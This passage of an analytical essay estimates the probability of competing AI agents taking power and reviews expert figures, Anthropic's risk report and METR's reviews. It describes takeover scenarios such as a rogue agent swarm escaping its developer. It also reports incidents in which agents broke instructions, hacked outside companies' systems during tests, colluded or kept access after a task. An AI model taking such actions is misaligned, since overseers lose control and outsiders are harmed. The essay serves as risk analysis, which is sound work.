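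A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. That headline makes his estimate sound more exact than it was, since he was mainly saying which of two very different figures was closer.

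Christiano's definition mentions AI systems in the plural, so it could include rivals. But the route to takeover that he described to Patel starts inside one company. In the summary given in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a rogue swarm of agents gains control of its developer and escapes. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. If those copies worked together, they would be one contender, and the first premise would be false.

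Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AIs could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen gives no probability for such a takeover.

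In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight linked claims. Two of these are that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that people would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and prevention failed 40% of the time, the risk from this source would be 0.8%. Anthropic tries to address risks from other sources by claiming that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

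In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement may not apply to more capable models. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

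METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That matters for the first premise because automated research could turn a small lead into a large one.

Neither review estimates what would happen if several companies' agents competed. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated research and the production of chemical and biological weapons, and does not claim to cover every risk.

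None of these judgements can stand in for an estimate of the battleground, because each could be right without a battleground, and each leaves out some battlegrounds:

| Judgement | What could fit it without a battleground | A battleground it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano on takeover | One company's model seizes control | Rival agents control housing and credit, but an army could still shut them down |
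| Hubinger on extinction | One AI designs and releases a deadly virus | Everyone survives, but on terms set by competing AIs |
| Amodei on a swarm | Copies of one model take over the internet together | Agents compete for land, contracts and permits |
| METR on Anthropic's models | One model sabotages its developer's safety research | Later models from several companies fight or collude |

Christiano's estimate of about 50% therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of the battleground scenario, and taking a fraction of it wouldn't give a sound estimate of that probability.

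Some surveys of specialists have distinguished takeover by one AI from takeover by several. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. In one, a single hostile system quickly took over the world, and in another, several hostile systems gradually gained power. The second scenario came from a 2019 essay by Christiano. Even that scenario doesn't require rivalry, because several AIs could take over by cooperating.

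The 2022 survey by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey also made this distinction, but specialists rated each condition separately, so it is better evidence about the first premise than about the whole argument. Neither survey gives a probability for the battleground scenario. Asking forecasters, for example, whether AIs from at least two independent developers will control important public services by 2035 in ways that no government can reverse could come closer.

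Some people object to giving such numbers at all. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that Hubinger's job title makes his 10% sound like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Cotra (2026) is much more worried than Gold in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, but she also considers the science of loss-of-control risk very immature. She says researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

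Gold is right that giving a number can make an author seem to know more than they do. But the lack of evidence also makes it hard to defend a figure close to zero. Ann's and Ben's estimates, 3% and 11%, are useful mainly because their workings show which premises the two disagree about.

### Three reasons to expect something else

Many sceptics think AI agents have no aims of their own and only carry out human instructions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers once held a similar view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks his arguments from that time are among the first that occur to people, and that others have long had replies to them. He remains very uncertain about the risk.

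One reply is that an agent can act as if it wanted something even if it has no desires. A chess program may want nothing, but it will still protect its king. The second premise is also about what agents do, so it doesn't depend on whether they have feelings or desires.

If agents only carry out instructions, they should fight when those instructions conflict and stop when people change the instructions. Anthropic's experiment with three programming agents partly fits this prediction, because many of the fights ended once the agents understood that they had conflicting instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit it less well, because they broke an explicit instruction about how to reach their assigned goal.

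AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, last edited in 2023, raises a related doubt. People don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. Accountants, for example, haven't lost control of their departments to calculators. The comparison is weaker for agents that can sign contracts and move money, but it is a good reason not to assume that people will lose their freedom just because agents are more capable. AI Impacts still saw a substantial risk that malign agents would control the future, although it found none of the arguments for this strongly compelling.

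Other sceptics expect people using AI to do more harm than AI acting on its own. Franzen, a technology journalist, worries most about people who use AI to oppress and kill others. He thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. He adds that if he is wrong, people could fight back with the help of equally powerful AIs.

Franzen's first argument is weak, because intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't obviously make it care about people. In his second, he hopes that rivals will keep one another in check, but that depends on some of the strongest AIs being both aligned and willing to act. His main claim could be right even if both arguments failed. If the risk from misuse were 20% and the risk from a battleground were 10%, misuse would be the greater risk, but a battleground would still be worth preventing.

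If misuse is the main danger, investigators of the worst incidents should usually find a person who ordered the harm. Better control of agents would then do little good if it only made them more obedient to criminals or dictators. A battleground would produce serious incidents involving agents from different owners, none of whom had ordered the harm.

A third group regards the incidents of 2026 as engineering faults. Anthropic took this position in a letter to Congress, where it called Claude's hacking of outsiders' systems mainly "a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test. The company later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

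Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into real companies' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

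Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to misbehave, so its rate when it does have the chance is probably higher. An automatic filter reduced the transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude itself then reviewed. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four cases. The larger search is good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic, but it can't rule out misconduct that the filter or Claude failed to recognise.

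Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one in AISI's tests both to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what they did.

If the incidents are engineering faults, they should become rare once companies fix their tests, even as agents become more capable. If they come from habits that models learn in training, similar behaviour should also appear in correctly built systems and in other kinds of work. For a while, stronger barriers could make it hard to tell which explanation is right.

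### What should change an estimate

An observation should change an estimate only if it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose there is a 60% chance that investigators will catch rival companies' agents secretly colluding on a large scale within two years if a battleground is coming, and a 12% chance if it isn't. Ann, who started at 3%, should then move to about 13% if investigators catch such agents. She should move to about 1.4% if two years pass and they don't, provided somebody was looking.

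| Premise | Would make it more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Many capable agents act at once and none dominates | Leading companies remain weeks apart after AI takes over most of their research | One company pulls far ahead, or a government merges the leading projects |
| Many of them seek power | Agents keep money or passwords after their task ends | Agents from several developers give these up, even when they have no sign that anyone is watching |
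| Their dealings go badly for people | Agents with different owners collude or sabotage one another in ordinary business | Such agents routinely settle disputes without passing the cost to customers |
| People lose freedoms | People can get housing, credit or a hearing only on agents' terms | People can easily switch providers, and courts overturn agents' decisions |
| Law, oversight and rival AIs fail to prevent it | Agents keep their access for months after someone discovers them | Companies and regulators remove agents quickly, and other AIs report them |

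Some observations would affect more than one estimate. A sudden lead for one company would make a lasting battleground less likely but a takeover by one AI more likely.

Good behaviour in a familiar safety test should change an estimate of the scenario's likelihood very little. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on such tests. She recommends that outside investigators publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. For the battleground scenario, the most useful investigations would follow agents from several companies through ordinary work over many months, and record what they kept, whom they helped and whether people could still remove them.
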